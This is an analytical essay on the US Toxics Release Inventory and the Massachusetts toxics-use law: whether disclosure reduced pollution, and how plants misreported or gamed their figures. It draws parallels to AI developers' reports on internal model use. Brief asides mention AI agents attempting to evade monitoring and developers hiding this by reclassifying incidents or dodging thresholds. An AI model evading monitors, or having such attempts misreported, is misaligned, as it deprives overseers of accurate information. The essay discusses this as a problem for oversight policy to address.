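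Much of that decline came early. The EPA put the fall between 1988 and 1994 at more than 45%, according to *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions* (Bui, 2005), though the list used for that figure may have differed slightly.

For the longer list, EPA's *Introduction to the 2023 TRI National Analysis* gives a 54% decline in releases over 25 years, during which the US economy grew by 75%. This implies that facilities reported releasing about 7 billion pounds in 1998, more than in 1988 because mines and power plants had started reporting. Borst (2025), in *EPA*, an article for the news service E&E News, writes that reported releases rose from 3.05 billion pounds in 2021 to 3.28 billion in 2022 and 3.35 billion in 2023, although they were still 21% lower than a decade earlier.

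All these totals add together very different substances, counting a pound of arsenic the same as a pound of acetone. The cheapest way for a company to improve its total is therefore to cut releases that are large by weight and easy to reduce.

### Whether disclosure caused the fall

*Rethinking Environmental Disclosure*, a law review article, says that the inventory "seemed to" cut pollution simply by making companies disclose it, and that scholars hailed a third wave of environmental law. To test this, a researcher would need to know what releases would have been without the inventory. Bennear, Baker and colleagues (2008) explain why this is hard in *The Effectiveness of Information Disclosure*, a presentation to an EPA workshop. Release figures exist only for plants that had to report, and only for the years in which they had to, so researchers can't compare those plants with non-reporting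 plants or with their own releases before reporting began.

Without data from earlier years, no one can tell how much of the fall in toxic releases the inventory caused. If releases had already been falling by 5% a year, the same trend would have produced a 26% fall between 1988 and 1994 without the inventory, which is more than half of the fall that the EPA reported. If releases had been rising, the inventory had a larger effect than the raw figures suggest.

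Other policies were also at work. The 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act strengthened many of the rules on common air pollutants such as sulphur dioxide. Around the same time, the EPA invited companies to join 33/50, a voluntary programme that aimed to cut releases and transfers of 17 high-priority chemicals by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995, according to Grayson (1992), in *The Pollution Prevention Act of 1990*. The EPA drew these chemicals from the inventory's list and needed the inventory's figures to check whether companies were keeping their word. Any cuts the programme achieved therefore depended on disclosure, so it was not really a rival explanation.

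Bui tried to separate these causes for oil refineries, which are a good test case because they make well-understood products from crude oil and so can't easily replace a listed chemical with an unlisted one. She linked their toxic releases to confidential census data on what each plant bought, produced and spent on pollution control.

The clean-up was real. Between 1988 and 1995 refineries' toxic releases to the air fell by about 40%, although the industry produced more fuel. From 1987 to 1992 refineries used more benzene, toluene, xylene and sulphuric acid but reported releasing less of them. (Toxic releases to water rose by more than half, but from such a low level that the increase was under 3 million pounds, against a fall of 42 million pounds to the air.)

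Disclosure alone did not explain this. Refineries that spent more on controlling ordinary, non-toxic air pollution also released less toxic pollution for their size. In counties that failed national air quality standards, where plants face stricter rules, refineries' overall toxic releases were 2.6 pounds lower per barrel of daily capacity, when the average release was 8.7 pounds. The equipment refineries installed to control ordinary pollution was apparently catching toxic pollution too. Bui concluded that people had overestimated the benefits of disclosure and underestimated those of conventional regulation.

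Bui also compared refineries across three groups of states. The first did nothing beyond the federal inventory. The second added measures such as extra reporting, technical help or grants, and the third set numerical targets for cutting toxic releases, from 10% to 70%. Refineries in the second group were no cleaner than those in the first. In the third group, toxic releases fell by at least 10 pounds per barrel of daily capacity after the state adopted its target. Bui estimates that moving an average refinery from the first group to the third would cut its releases by 86%.

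That estimate is so large that it warrants caution. Refineries in the states with targets started out by far the dirtiest, so they probably had the most cheap improvements to make. Bui adjusts for each plant's starting level, but such adjustments rarely remove the whole problem. If her result is even roughly right, though, the inventory worked mainly by showing state governments where to set limits.

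None of these studies shows what share of the national fall disclosure caused. Bui studied only refineries, and wrote that "there may never be definitive evidence" on whether disclosure alone works. The later decline is also hard to attribute to disclosure. EPA (2024) reports that electric utilities drove a 26% drop in air releases over the ten years to 2022. Utilities were closing coal-fired power stations in those years, for reasons that had little to do with the inventory.

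### Investors

The EPA first published the figures in June 1989, and investors were among the first readers researchers studied. *Pollution as News* (Hamilton, 1995) examined whether the data were new to journalists and shareholders, and they apparently were. Journalists paid more attention to companies with higher pollution figures, and the reporting companies' shares fell on the day of publication by more than market movements could explain.

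Studies of this kind estimate an "abnormal return", the difference between a share's actual return on the day of the news and the return predicted from how it normally moves with the market. If r is the share's return that day and m is the market's, the abnormal return is r − (a + b × m), where a and b are estimated from earlier data. An average well below zero across many companies suggests that the news hurt them.

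Konar and Cohen (1997), in *Information as Regulation*, found that the companies whose share prices fell the most on the day the toxic release data were published later cut their emissions the most. This is the closest the research comes to showing the full sequence, in which a company reports its emissions, readers react and the company changes its conduct.

The pattern has other possible explanations, however. Companies with shockingly high figures probably had the most waste to cut cheaply. And because the first year's estimates were poor, some of those figures were probably too high by accident and would have fallen the next year anyway. Konar and Cohen's result is consistent with investors forcing the cuts, but also with managers seeing the same bad figures as investors and reacting to them directly.

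Bui found a statistical problem in the earlier share price studies, which had treated each company as a separate piece of evidence. Every company's data came out on the same day, so anything else that happened that day affected many of them together. If the abnormal returns of N companies each have variance s² and each pair has correlation c, the variance of their average is (s²/N) × (1 + (N − 1) × c), and the earlier studies in effect set c to zero.

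Even a small correlation between companies' returns can make a loss look more significant than it is. On the day of the first release, the roughly 50 oil companies in Bui's sample lost 0.7% on average, with a standard error of 0.3%, which would normally count as significant. If the correlation between their returns were only 0.1, the variance of the average would be 5.9 times as large and the standard error would rise to about 0.73%, so the loss could easily be chance.

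Bui dealt with the problem by treating the companies as a single portfolio. Of the 50 trading days she examined around the annual releases, only four had returns that differed significantly from zero, two positive and two negative. Chance alone would produce two or three such days. Oil companies that did not report to the inventory performed about as well as those that did.

Her correction probably weakens both Hamilton's finding and Konar and Cohen's, but she applied it only to oil companies, whose shares depend heavily on the price of crude. Investors may care more about toxic releases in other industries. *The informational value of Toxics Release Inventory performance* (2013) compared three highly polluting industries and found that the market reacted differently to each. Bui also describes work by Khanna and colleagues on chemical companies, which found that investors reacted more strongly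 as the yearly figures let them compare a company with its own past. Companies whose shares fell then cut their on-site releases but also sent more waste elsewhere.

Cohen (2001) looked back on his work with Konar in *Information as a Policy Instrument in Protecting the Environment* and admitted that researchers still did not understand why disclosure worked. He cited several studies of oil spills and prosecutions which found that share prices fell by about as much as the expected fines and clean-up costs, with no extra loss for a damaged reputation. If the same is true of toxic releases, investors were mostly predicting what regulators and courts would do. Disclosure to investors would then put little pressure on companies where the likely penalties are small, as they are under SB 53.

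### Neighbours

People who live next to the plants have the most obvious reason to read the inventory. If they cared about the figures and believed them, houses near the worst polluters should have lost value when the data came out and gained value as releases fell.

Bui and Mayer tested whether publishing toxic release data affected house prices in Massachusetts between 1987 and 1992. They used price indexes built from repeated sales of the same houses, so that differences between neighbourhoods would not distort the results. Both publication and the later reductions in releases had virtually no effect on prices. The estimates were precise enough to rule out a gain of more than 0.5% even where releases fell unusually far. The result was the same in towns where many people read newspapers, which weakens the explanation that residents had not heard about the releases. The size of the reductions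 was also unrelated to any sign that a community was able or willing to organise against polluters.

Moulton, Sanders and Wentland describe how a later expansion of the inventory allowed a better test, because the industries that joined in 1998 had been polluting for years before the public first saw their figures in 2000. In an earlier version of that work, Sanders compared house prices across more than 1,000 zip codes before and after publication, and found that prices fell by 2–3% where newly reporting plants were located. The pollution had not suddenly changed, so the fall suggests that residents learned something from the figures.

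Both results may be right. Power plants and mines release far more than most factories, and by 2000 people could look up local figures online much more easily than in 1989. But a fall in house prices shows only that buyers read the data, and the factory's owner does not bear that loss. Bui and Mayer point out that a company might even benefit, since cheaper land makes it easier to expand. For neighbours to change a company's conduct, enough of them have to care, organising has to be easy, and they have to resist leaving the work to others.

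There is some evidence that organised groups managed this. Cohen cites a comparison of states that found larger cuts in toxic releases where environmental organisations had more members. This seems hard to reconcile with what Bui and Mayer found within Massachusetts, though national groups may put pressure on companies in ways that a comparison of towns would miss. States with many environmentalists also tend to have stricter environmental laws, so the comparison does not separate the effect of activists from the effect of regulators.

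Toffel (2012) argues in *Toxics Release Inventory* that toxic chemicals worry the people who live near a plant, but greenhouse gases affect the whole world and so give no particular community a reason to object. AI developers also lack neighbours with a particular reason to object, because a catastrophe caused by an internal AI model could happen far from the company's offices.

### Managers and newly listed chemicals

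The 1995 expansion of the chemical list seemed to offer a chance to observe how companies respond to disclosure from the beginning. In *How Firms Respond to Mandatory Information Disclosure*, a 2011 draft of a paper published in 2013, Doshi, Dowell and Toffel followed 243 of the new chemicals at 38,086 facilities from 1995 to 2000 to see which kinds of facility improved most.

Facilities in the same city as their company's headquarters did better than distant ones, and privately owned companies did better than those listed on the stock market. The published version, *How firms respond to mandatory information disclosure* (Doshi, Dowell and Toffel, 2013), adds that facilities improved faster when the same company had others nearby. Managers who live near a plant may be more embarrassed by its figures, and can more easily send engineers to fix it. The result for private companies counts against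 the theory that share prices drive improvement, because these companies have no share price to protect.

The facilities that "improved" were those whose figures for the new chemicals rose more slowly. The draft shows that the average facility's figures went up. Over six years they rose by 0.42 on a logarithmic scale at facilities near their headquarters and by 0.68 at the rest, and by 0.40 for private companies and 0.75 for listed ones. Some of the increase may reflect companies learning to count the new chemicals properly, and the measure includes waste that plants treated or sent away as well as what they released. Still, the first years of disclosure for these chemicals did not bring a fall like the one that followed 1988.

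Disclosure may still have worked for the new chemicals, because the figures might have risen faster without it. The study compares reporting facilities with one another, so it can't measure the effect of having to report. The companies may also have made the easy changes already. A plant that overhauled its processes after its first reports in the 1980s could have cut its releases of the new chemicals along with the old ones, before it had to report the new ones.

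Managers probably mattered in the early years too, though the evidence is mostly anecdotal. Cohen says many corporate environmental managers told him they closely watched their competitors' figures to see who was leading and where their own company ranked. Tomar later credited this kind of benchmarking for much of the fall in greenhouse gas emissions. Benchmarking works best when companies report the same quantities in the same way, which the inventory's standard form ensured. AI developers' risk reports have no common measure.

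### Regulators

Researchers can study how regulators respond to the disclosures more cleanly than how other readers do. Plants that are exempt from reporting leave no release figures, but the government records its inspections of them anyway, so researchers can compare inspections at plants that report and plants that don't. The 2024 LSE article describes such a comparison, which found that regulators inspected facilities 27% more often after the facilities began to disclose. These inspections were under the Clean Air Act, which is separate from the inventory. The published study, *Bureaucratic response to performance information*, attributes the increase to new information in the disclosures.

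An earlier conference abstract on the same question, *Information Disclosure and Regulatory Activities* (Li, 2019), reported the opposite, that regulators significantly reduced their activity at facilities that disclosed. The published result deserves more weight, but the reversal suggests that the answer depends on the method of comparison. Li also found that regulators did not seem to react when a facility's figures changed from year to year. They may have used the inventory to find out which plants handled toxic chemicals, and paid less attention to the amounts.

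More inspections do not necessarily mean less pollution, but the increase in inspections and Bui's finding on state targets suggest that, of the inventory's readers, regulators were the most likely to have changed what companies did. These regulators could enter plants and set and enforce limits, powers that SB 53 does not give California's Office of Emergency Services.

State governments also helped the public use the data. Some published the raw figures for plants in their state, while others turned them into reports that a layperson could follow. Bae, Wilcoxen and Popp found in *Information Disclosure Policy* that publishing the raw figures reduced the pounds of chemicals that plants released but had little effect on the risk to people's health. Companies had apparently cut the total weight, which everyone could see, but the most dangerous chemicals contributed little to that total.

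## How accurate toxic release reports were and how firms gamed them

The toxic release figures were good enough to show that many American factories became cleaner, but they probably overstated the improvement. Some plants never filed a report, and many others filed rough estimates, some of which were far too low. The best-measured distortion was legal, and there is much less evidence that companies lied. In Massachusetts, up to 40% of the reported decline in the 1990s may have come from plants that fell below the reporting threshold and no longer had to declare their releases.

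*Validity and Self-Reported Data* (Long, Stretesky and colleagues, 2023) uses "misreporting" for any inaccurate figure, whether caused by fraud, a typing error or a poor instrument. Regulators need to know the cause, because fines can deter fraud but cannot help a manager who has no way to measure a leak. For judging whether pollution fell, the cause matters less than whether the error changed over time.

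### Errors in the level and errors in the trend

If a plant's true releases fall 20%, from 100 tons a year to 80, its reports could give very different impressions depending on the error in them.

| What the plant does | First year (tons) | Later year (tons) | Reported change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports accurately | 100 | 80 | −20% |
| Always counts half its releases | 50 | 40 | −20% |
| Always misses the same 40 tons | 60 | 40 | −33% |
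| Counts 90% at first and 70% later | 90 | 56 | −38% |
| Counts 50% at first and 90% later | 50 | 72 | +44% |

A plant that reports the same fraction of its toxic releases every year understates the total but still reports the correct percentage change. If it instead omits the same number of tons every year, a real cut looks like a larger percentage reduction than it was, because the reported starting figure is too small. If the fraction it reports changes, reported releases can fall while actual releases rise, or the reverse.

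### Plants that did not file

It is hard to find out why plants failed to file because officials know only about the ones they have caught. Brehm and Hamilton (1996), in *Noncompliance in Environmental Reporting*, addressed this problem with 1991 data on Minnesota facilities. Their statistical model jointly estimated which facilities the law covered, which of those broke it, and which violations officials would detect.

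Brehm and Hamilton found that ignorance of the reporting rules explained violations better than evasion did. The violators tended to be small facilities that released or transferred small amounts of toxic chemicals, so their missing reports probably lowered the national totals only slightly. Those gaps may also have made the national decline in releases look smaller than it was, because small plants that learned about the law and began to file would have added existing releases to later totals.

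The AI developers that must send California internal-use summaries would have little excuse for not knowing the rules, since all of them are large enough to afford lawyers.

### Honest errors in the estimates

Plants may estimate their releases by any of four methods. According to the Sierra Club (2023), an environmental campaign group, all four can be very accurate, but the one plants use most often relies most heavily on assumptions and subjective judgement. Observers considered the earliest figures poor, but most believed that accuracy later improved, according to a paper in EPA's *Corporate Environmental Behavior and the Effectiveness of Government Interventions* (2004), a collection from an agency workshop.

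In 2018 EPA began requiring oil refineries to measure benzene, which causes cancer, at their fence lines. The Environmental Integrity Project, a campaign group, worked with two air pollution modelling specialists to compare the 2019 readings at two refineries in the Houston area and one in New Mexico with the emissions those refineries had estimated and reported. The refineries had under-reported their benzene by as much as 28-fold, according to the news site Oil & Gas Watch.

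The 28-fold gap is the most extreme result from only three refineries, so it doesn't show how large the average error is. The comparison also depends on a model of how benzene spreads between the equipment and the monitor, but the model would have to be very inaccurate to produce a gap that large on its own.

Emissions formulas can fail to capture differences in how much refineries leak. According to the Environmental Defense Fund, benzene levels at refinery fence lines between 2018 and 2023 were more than five times as high in Texas and Louisiana as in California and Washington, and differences in refinery capacity did not explain this well. Estimates based on refinery size would have missed most of that difference.

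Companies' reports and air monitors have also given conflicting pictures of pollution. In 2008 public officials in Houston said that benzene in the area had increased, and 13 state monitors had detected unhealthy concentrations. The chemical industry replied that benzene emissions in Harris County, which includes most of the city, had fallen by 12% between 2004 and 2006, a figure that came from companies' own reports. The two sides may have been describing different periods, but a resident who looked only at the reports would have concluded that the air was improving.

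These errors affect the trend if plants leave out the same leaks every year. For example, a refinery's counted releases might fall from 50 tons to 30, in line with the 40% fall Bui found for the industry, while another 100 tons leak uncounted each year. Its true releases would then fall from 150 tons to 130, or only 13%.

### Checking the reports against air monitors

*Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (de Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) more systematically compared the air emissions that plants reported with the concentrations that EPA's pollution monitors measured. It found that large reported drops in emissions did not always come with similar drops in measured concentrations.

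Some mismatch between reported emissions and monitor readings is to be expected even if every plant reports accurately. Monitors also pick up pollution from traffic and small businesses, and the weather affects their readings. If a plant causes half the benzene at a monitor and cuts its emissions by 40%, the concentration there falls by only 20%. The mismatch is therefore a reason to doubt the size of the reported decline, but it can't show that any particular plant reported inaccurately.

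There is also evidence that the reports contained real information. *Fetal Exposures to Toxic Releases and Infant Health* (Currie and Schmieder, 2008) combined the inventory with birth and death records and found that exposure to reported releases before birth was associated with shorter pregnancies and lower birth weight. Several chemicals linked to developmental harm also raised the probability of infant death. If plants had invented their figures, the figures should not have predicted infant health. Random errors in the reports would normally make such a relationship harder to find.

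### Benford's law

De Marchi and Hamilton also examined the first digits of the reported figures. In many collections of numbers that range from very small to very large, more numbers begin with 1 than with 2, more with 2 than with 3, and so on down to 9. Benford's law gives the expected share of numbers whose first digit is d:

P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

About 30% of the numbers should begin with 1, 18% with 2 and less than 5% with 9. A quantity that grows at a steady percentage rate, for example, must double to get from 1,000 to 2,000 but grow by only 11% to get from 9,000 to 10,000, so it spends far longer with 1 as its first digit than with 9. People who invent numbers rarely reproduce this pattern, so accountants use it to look for fraud.

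Honest numbers don't always follow Benford's law, under which first digits become steadily less common from 1 to 9, so de Marchi and Hamilton compared the reports with monitor readings. Where the measured concentrations followed the law, they expected the reported emissions to follow it too. The reports for lead and nitric acid did not, and de Marchi and Hamilton concluded that plants were not giving accurate estimates for these two heavily regulated chemicals.

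This does not establish that the plants were dishonest, because a shared rule of thumb can produce the same kind of anomaly as fraud. If many plants handled about 25,000 pounds of a chemical and all assumed that 2% escaped, their reported amounts would cluster around 500 pounds, and too many would begin with a 5.

The test can also miss serious understatement. Multiplying every number by the same factor leaves the Benford pattern intact, so an industry in which every plant reported half its true releases would pass. The inventory's figures seem to fit Benford's law when researchers look beyond a few chemicals. This is evidence against widespread fabrication, but it gives little indication of whether the numbers are too low.

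Lead reporting seems to have become more accurate. Zahren, Iverson and colleagues (2014), in *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved*, used Benford's law to look for statistical anomalies over time in plants' reports of lead emissions and of lead sent off site, and found that accuracy had improved. This improvement makes the trend in reported releases harder to interpret, because a plant that used to miss half its lead and now counts nearly all of it will appear to have become dirtier.

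### Changes of method

Graham and Miller (2001), in *Disclosure of Toxic Releases in the United States*, use the term "paper changes" for changes in reported waste that come only from how a plant estimates or classifies it. They cite a study that attributed half of the waste reductions plants reported between 1991 and 1994 to paper changes.

The study suggests that reductions on paper only were common, but it does not justify halving the inventory's famous decline in releases. It covered total waste, most of which plants recycle or treat rather than release, and it started in 1991, when releases had already been falling for several years.

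The most direct way to tell a real reduction from one that exists only on paper is to ask the plant. *Are toxics release inventory reductions real?* (Natan and Miller, 1998) describes a telephone survey in which the Hampshire Research Institute did this, looking at how much of the reported reductions came from changes in plant operations and in production levels. A factory that makes less during a recession releases less, but that drop is not an effect of disclosure. The survey also relied on plants to report on themselves. Since few managers would describe a genuine clean-up as an accounting change, a survey like this is more likely to undercount paper reductions than to overcount them.

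Method changes can also raise the figures, so not every change is an attempt to look better. According to Graham and Miller, the pulp and paper industry's trade association used new estimating methods for 1994, and some mills' reported air emissions of methanol increased tenfold.

A company can mislead even when each of the four permitted methods is honest, because it can choose which result to report. If each method is equally likely to come out too high or too low, and the errors are independent, a company that tries all four and files the lowest figure will understate its releases 15 times out of 16. If it does this every year, the reported level will be too low, but the trend may be roughly right. If it starts only after its first bad publicity, it will report a reduction that didn't happen.

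No one has documented this kind of gaming in reports on internal AI use, so any parallel is an inference. For example, a developer could use several methods to estimate how often its agents misbehave, then report the lowest estimate.

### Deliberate understatement

A wrong figure alone does not prove that a company lied. In Tonawanda, a small town near Buffalo, New York, dozens of residents blamed their illnesses on an ageing plant that made coke for smelting iron. They tested the air themselves with buckets and hand-held vacuums, and in 2004 they found benzene at about 500 times the state's health guideline. Regulators required the plant to make some repairs, but the emissions continued.

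About five years later EPA inspectors raided the Tonawanda Coke plant and found benzene escaping at a rate of 91 tons a year, according to the Center for Public Integrity, a nonprofit news organisation. That was about 27 times the 6,754 pounds the company had reported to the inventory.

The gap is too large to be a rounding error. But we can't tell from it whether anyone at the company knew the true amount, because a formula that ignored leaks from old equipment could have produced the same result. The worst of the three refineries was off by a similar factor, and we can't tell from the measurements whether it lied or estimated badly.

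The reporting rules accept reasonable estimates from whatever data a plant already has, so a manager who suspects a leak is safer not measuring it. This is part of why nobody knows how much of the inventory's error was deliberate. False figures can also go uncorrected for years. In the Tonawanda case, five years passed between the residents' test and the raid, even though the residents had said where to look.

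A developer could probably understate the risks of its internal models without making up any figures. For example, it could describe a model's attempt to evade monitoring as an ordinary software fault, and outsiders would struggle to prove otherwise.

### Dropping below the threshold

A plant that uses 10,100 pounds of a solvent in a year, just above the 10,000-pound reporting threshold, must report the 2,000 pounds it releases. If it uses 9,900 pounds the next year and again releases 2,000, its reported release falls to zero, although it has cut its use by only 2% and its pollution not at all.

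This effect accumulates. If ten such plants each report 2,000 pounds at first, and one drops below the threshold each year, the reported total will fall from 20,000 pounds to 10,000 in five years while actual releases stay the same.

In *What do we really know?*, Bennear (2008) estimated how much this mattered in Massachusetts. The state requires plants to report both how much of each chemical they use and how much they release. Its form also includes an optional question about why a plant stopped reporting on a chemical.

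The longer 2004 version of the study, in EPA's workshop papers, found 3,758 cases between 1990 and 1999 in which a plant reported on a chemical one year and not the next. Plants gave a reason in 1,271 of them. In 844 of those, about two-thirds, the plant was still using the chemical but in a quantity below the reporting threshold. In only 60 cases had it eliminated the chemical without replacing it.

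For the plants that gave no reason, Bennear predicted one from their industry, the year, their past releases and how far above the threshold they had been. Bennear then had to estimate how much plants below the threshold were still releasing, and the size of the state's improvement depends heavily on that estimate.

| Assumption about plants that dropped below the threshold | Fall in total releases, 1991–1999 |
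|---|---|
| They release nothing, as users of the data normally assume | 54% |
| Their releases shrink by about 5% a year | 36% |
| They go on releasing the last amount they reported | 31% |

The first and last rows differ by 23 percentage points, or roughly 40% of the reported decline. That share is an upper limit. It fell to 15% when Bennear counted only the plants that had themselves said they were below the threshold.

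The assumption behind the upper limit is less extreme than it looks. In 287 cases, a plant dropped below the threshold and later had to resume reporting on the same chemical. On average, the plant was releasing 796 pounds more when it resumed reporting than when it stopped. But these plants stayed near the threshold, and others may have kept cutting their use permanently.

The study does not show that plants aimed for the threshold. Plants already close to 10,000 pounds were more likely to drop below it, but this would also happen if their use varied from year to year. An unusually large number of plants just under 10,000 pounds would be better evidence of gaming, but plants below the threshold don't have to report how much they use.

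Whatever the motive, the threshold makes it risky to compare plants. Bennear divided them into four equal groups by reported releases, then added the missing releases using the upper-limit assumption. Up to 45% of the plants changed groups. Of those that had looked cleanest, 66% moved to a worse group, while only 24% of those that had looked dirtiest moved to a better one. Even when Bennear used only the plants' own explanations, a third of the apparently cleanest plants were in the wrong group. The reports were therefore fairly good evidence that a plant was dirty but poor evidence that it was clean.

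The national effect could be larger than the one in Massachusetts, but it is more likely to be smaller. Plants in Massachusetts released about 23,000 pounds each on average, against 166,000 elsewhere, so more of them may have been near the threshold. According to Graham and Miller, 50 manufacturing plants accounted for 31% of national releases in 1999, and plants that big are unlikely to drop off the register by using slightly less of a solvent. However, federal law sets higher thresholds for some activities than Massachusetts does, which could make the national effect larger.

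If a law required reports only on AI agents that worked unsupervised for more than a day, a developer might restart its agents every 23 hours to avoid reporting, though this is also a guess.

### Reclassifying, moving and replacing waste

Companies can also reclassify their waste after reporting begins, which distorts the trend in reported waste as well as the level. Graham and Miller give the example of a plant that calls an activity on-site recycling one year, which it has to report, and "in-process recovery" the next, which it does not. An AI developer could probably do something similar by recording an agent's everyday work on company code as part of an evaluation.

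Regulators themselves sometimes change the reporting categories. EPA announced a small fall in toxic releases for 2004, but it came mainly from a change in the reporting standards for mines, according to OMB Watch's *EPA Releases 2004 Toxic Release Inventory, Draws Questionable Conclusions*. The change cut reported mining pollution by 14%, and without it the national total would have risen slightly. Releases into water rose by 10%.

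Moving waste off site is harder to hide because plants have to report the transfers, so it misleads only readers who look at the on-site figures alone. In Massachusetts, reported on-site releases fell by 71% between 1991 and 1999, but the total including waste sent elsewhere fell by 54%. Neither figure is exactly right, because the first leaves out waste that others disposed of and the second includes some material sent for recycling.

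Nationally, off-site disposal rose by 53% between 1993 and 1998. EPA officials asked some of the plants responsible and learned that they had sent metal to landfill because a major recycler had raised its prices, so the increase was not necessarily an attempt to look cleaner. Over roughly the same years, land disposal of metals rose by 185 million pounds and transfers to recyclers fell by 169 million. Most of the apparent increase in pollution was therefore metal going to land disposal instead of to recyclers. The equivalent in AI might be a developer handing risky work to a contractor or partner company whose use of the model the developer's own report does not cover.

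Substitution is the hardest of these practices to measure, because a plant that switches to an unlisted chemical reports nothing about the new one. Unlisted chemicals were not necessarily safe, since the original list was not a careful ranking of dangers. Graham and Miller describe it as a "politically expedient shortcut" that combined lists New Jersey and Maryland had drawn up for their own purposes.

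Massachusetts plants gave 1,271 explanations for no longer reporting on a chemical, and in 87 of them, or about 7%, the plant said it had switched to a different chemical. The form does not show whether the new chemical was safer. Nationally, reported releases of known or suspected carcinogens fell by 16% between 1995 and 1999, compared with 7% for all chemicals, which suggests that companies were not just cutting harmless chemicals. But releases of styrene and formaldehyde, two of the three most heavily released carcinogens, rose by more than a fifth.

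AI developers could conceivably make the same kind of switch by moving research from a model that a reporting rule covers to a group of smaller models that the rule does not cover.

Publicity may have encouraged quick fixes. Journalists and campaigners used the inventory to publish lists of the top polluters, and many executives wanted above all to get off the list before the next one came out. They favoured better cleaning, maintenance and simple substitutions over redesigning a product or process, which takes years. Some of the quick fixes were real improvements, and the annual ranking gave companies a reason to make them promptly, but less reason to start the slower work of redesign.

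### How the government corrected the figures

The EPA responded to weak estimates by issuing guidance for particular industries and chemicals and auditing a small number of reports each year. Better guidance makes later figures more accurate but does not correct earlier ones, so it can itself create a false trend in reported releases.

Independent measurement avoids that problem if it continues for long enough. The fence-line rule for refineries came about three decades after the inventory began, too late to check the decline that made the inventory famous. Texas officials instead compared the hydrocarbons they measured in Houston's air with what companies had reported, and calculated factors for scaling up the reported amounts. Ten of the chemicals they examined were also in the national inventory.

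EPA can also lower the reporting thresholds. In 1999 it did so for chemicals that persist in the environment and build up in living things, and it later cut the threshold for lead to 100 pounds. The number of plants reporting on lead rose from 1,997 in 2000 to 8,444 in 2001, according to the paper in EPA's workshop collection, and reported releases of lead rose from 374 million pounds to 443 million. Plants that had not reported on lead the year before accounted for 33.5 million pounds, about half of the increase, so the old threshold had left out most of the plants but less than a tenth of the pollution.

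EPA estimated the cost of the first year of lead reporting under the new threshold at $80 million. In a 2004 paper, Bennear also proposed a much cheaper change, adding the Massachusetts question that asks plants why they stopped reporting to the federal form. Analysts could then check whether a fall in the national total came from cleaner plants or from plants that no longer had to report.

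## Massachusetts: reporting chemicals used inside the plant

Massachusetts law requires factories to report the toxic chemicals they use, as well as those they release, and to study how they could use less. Plants in states with planning laws like this one cut their releases more than plants elsewhere, though the extra improvement seems to have tapered off after about six years. The Massachusetts law is the closest of the older reporting regimes to reporting on internal AI use, because it covers a hazard while it is still inside the company.

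Massachusetts passed the Toxics Use Reduction Act in 1989. In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) call laws of this kind management-based regulation. These laws require a firm to analyse its own risks and plan how to reduce them, whereas most rules specify what equipment to install or what result to achieve. They consider a disclosure rule an elementary version of management-based regulation if its purpose is to make managers pay attention to the harm their firm does, but a planning rule demands much more work.

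### The annual report on use

The act has the same minimum plant size as the federal inventory and about the same thresholds, but the threshold is 1,000 pounds for chemicals the state considers especially hazardous. According to the Massachusetts Department of Environmental Protection's yearly *Toxics Use Reduction Information Release* (2026), 425 facilities reported on 130 chemicals in 2024.

For each chemical, a plant files the federal form on releases and a second form for the state. On the state form, the plant reports how many pounds it made, processed or otherwise used, how many it shipped in its products, and how many became "byproduct", which means waste before any treatment or recycling. Suppose a process leaves 10,000 pounds of waste solvent and the plant's incinerator destroys 9,900 of them. The plant releases 100 pounds but must report 10,000 pounds of byproduct, roughly the amount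 that could escape if the incinerator failed.

AI developers could report something similar by counting the rule-breaking actions that their agents attempt, including those that a monitor blocks. If a developer reports only the actions that succeed, outsiders can't tell whether its agents rarely try to break rules or often try and are blocked.

Reporting use also makes the figures easier to check. Under the state's regulation, MassDEP's *Toxics Use Reduction*, a plant must explain any large gap between the pounds it takes in and the pounds it ships or wastes. If it uses 100,000 pounds of a solvent, ships 60,000 and reports 20,000 as byproduct, it has to account for the other 20,000. The reason may be innocent, such as recycling or a chemical reaction that turned the solvent into something else. A dishonest plant could understate its use and its waste by the same amount, but its purchase records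 might reveal this. Inspectors can enter without a warrant and copy the records that the regulation requires.

The regulation also makes it harder for a plant to report reductions that exist only on paper. A plant must declare any new estimating method that would significantly alter its earlier figures, and the department can make it revise those figures. The plant must also explain any change of more than 10% in a production line's use or byproduct. If it discovers a gross error, it has 14 days to tell the department and another 30 to correct the report. Still, TURI (2026), the institute that the act created to help companies use fewer toxic chemicals, warns that the reported data "may be incomplete or erroneous".

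### The reduction plan and its summary

Every second year, the plant must also write or update a plan for using less of each chemical. The requirements are in the act itself (Massachusetts General Court, *Toxics use reduction plans*) and, in more detail, in the department's regulation.

1. Six months before the deadline, managers tell all employees which chemicals and production lines the plan will cover, and ask for suggestions.
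2. They draw a diagram of how each chemical moves through each line. They calculate how much the line uses and wastes per unit of product, and what the chemical really costs once they include disposal, protective equipment, insurance and possible lawsuits.
3. They list ways to use or waste less, such as a safer ingredient, a redesigned process or better maintenance. Treating the waste afterwards does not count, and neither does a change that merely moves the risk from the environment to the workers.
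4. They assess whether each option is feasible and what it would cost or save. The plan must give a schedule and the expected reductions for the options they choose, and a reason for each one they reject.
5. A senior manager signs the plan, and so does a planner whom the state has certified.

The planner certifies that the plan shows a "good faith and reasonable effort" to find and evaluate options, not that the plant chose good ones. To qualify, a planner takes a course and an exam. Planners who will certify only their own employer's plans can qualify instead with at least two years' experience in this kind of work. A plant can therefore have one of its own staff certify its plan, which makes the planner a weaker check than the outside auditor that Illinois will require for AI developers.

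The plant keeps the plan and sends the state a summary containing the planner's certificate, the expected change in pounds of chemicals used and wasted, and the options the plant considered and selected. Officials can ask to see the full plan, and MassDEP audits several each year. California's officials, by contrast, can't demand the assessments behind an AI developer's summary. The Massachusetts arrangement might suit facts too dangerous to send to a state office, such as how a developer's monitoring works, because officials could read them on the company's premises.

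### Trade secrets

A list of the chemicals a plant buys could help a competitor copy its product. The Massachusetts General Court's *Trade secret protection* lets a plant file two copies of a report, a complete one in an envelope marked confidential and a public one with the secret removed. If the secret is the name of a chemical, the public copy must still give its general class. The plant must show that it has kept the information secret, that no other law makes it public, and that disclosure would probably cause substantial competitive harm.

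Any resident of the state can challenge a secrecy claim, and the commissioner then has 60 days to decide whether the plant's explanation would justify secrecy if it were true. The state may include secret quantities in its published totals. Plants can't keep emissions data secret, so neighbours can find out what a plant releases even if the chemicals it uses are secret.

In 2024 just seven facilities claimed secrecy for 29% of the chemicals used in the state (163 million of 561 million pounds), but for only 7% of the byproduct. Publishing totals would protect AI developers less well because there are so few of them. If only two companies reported, each could subtract its own figure from the total to get its rival's.

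### How far use and waste fell

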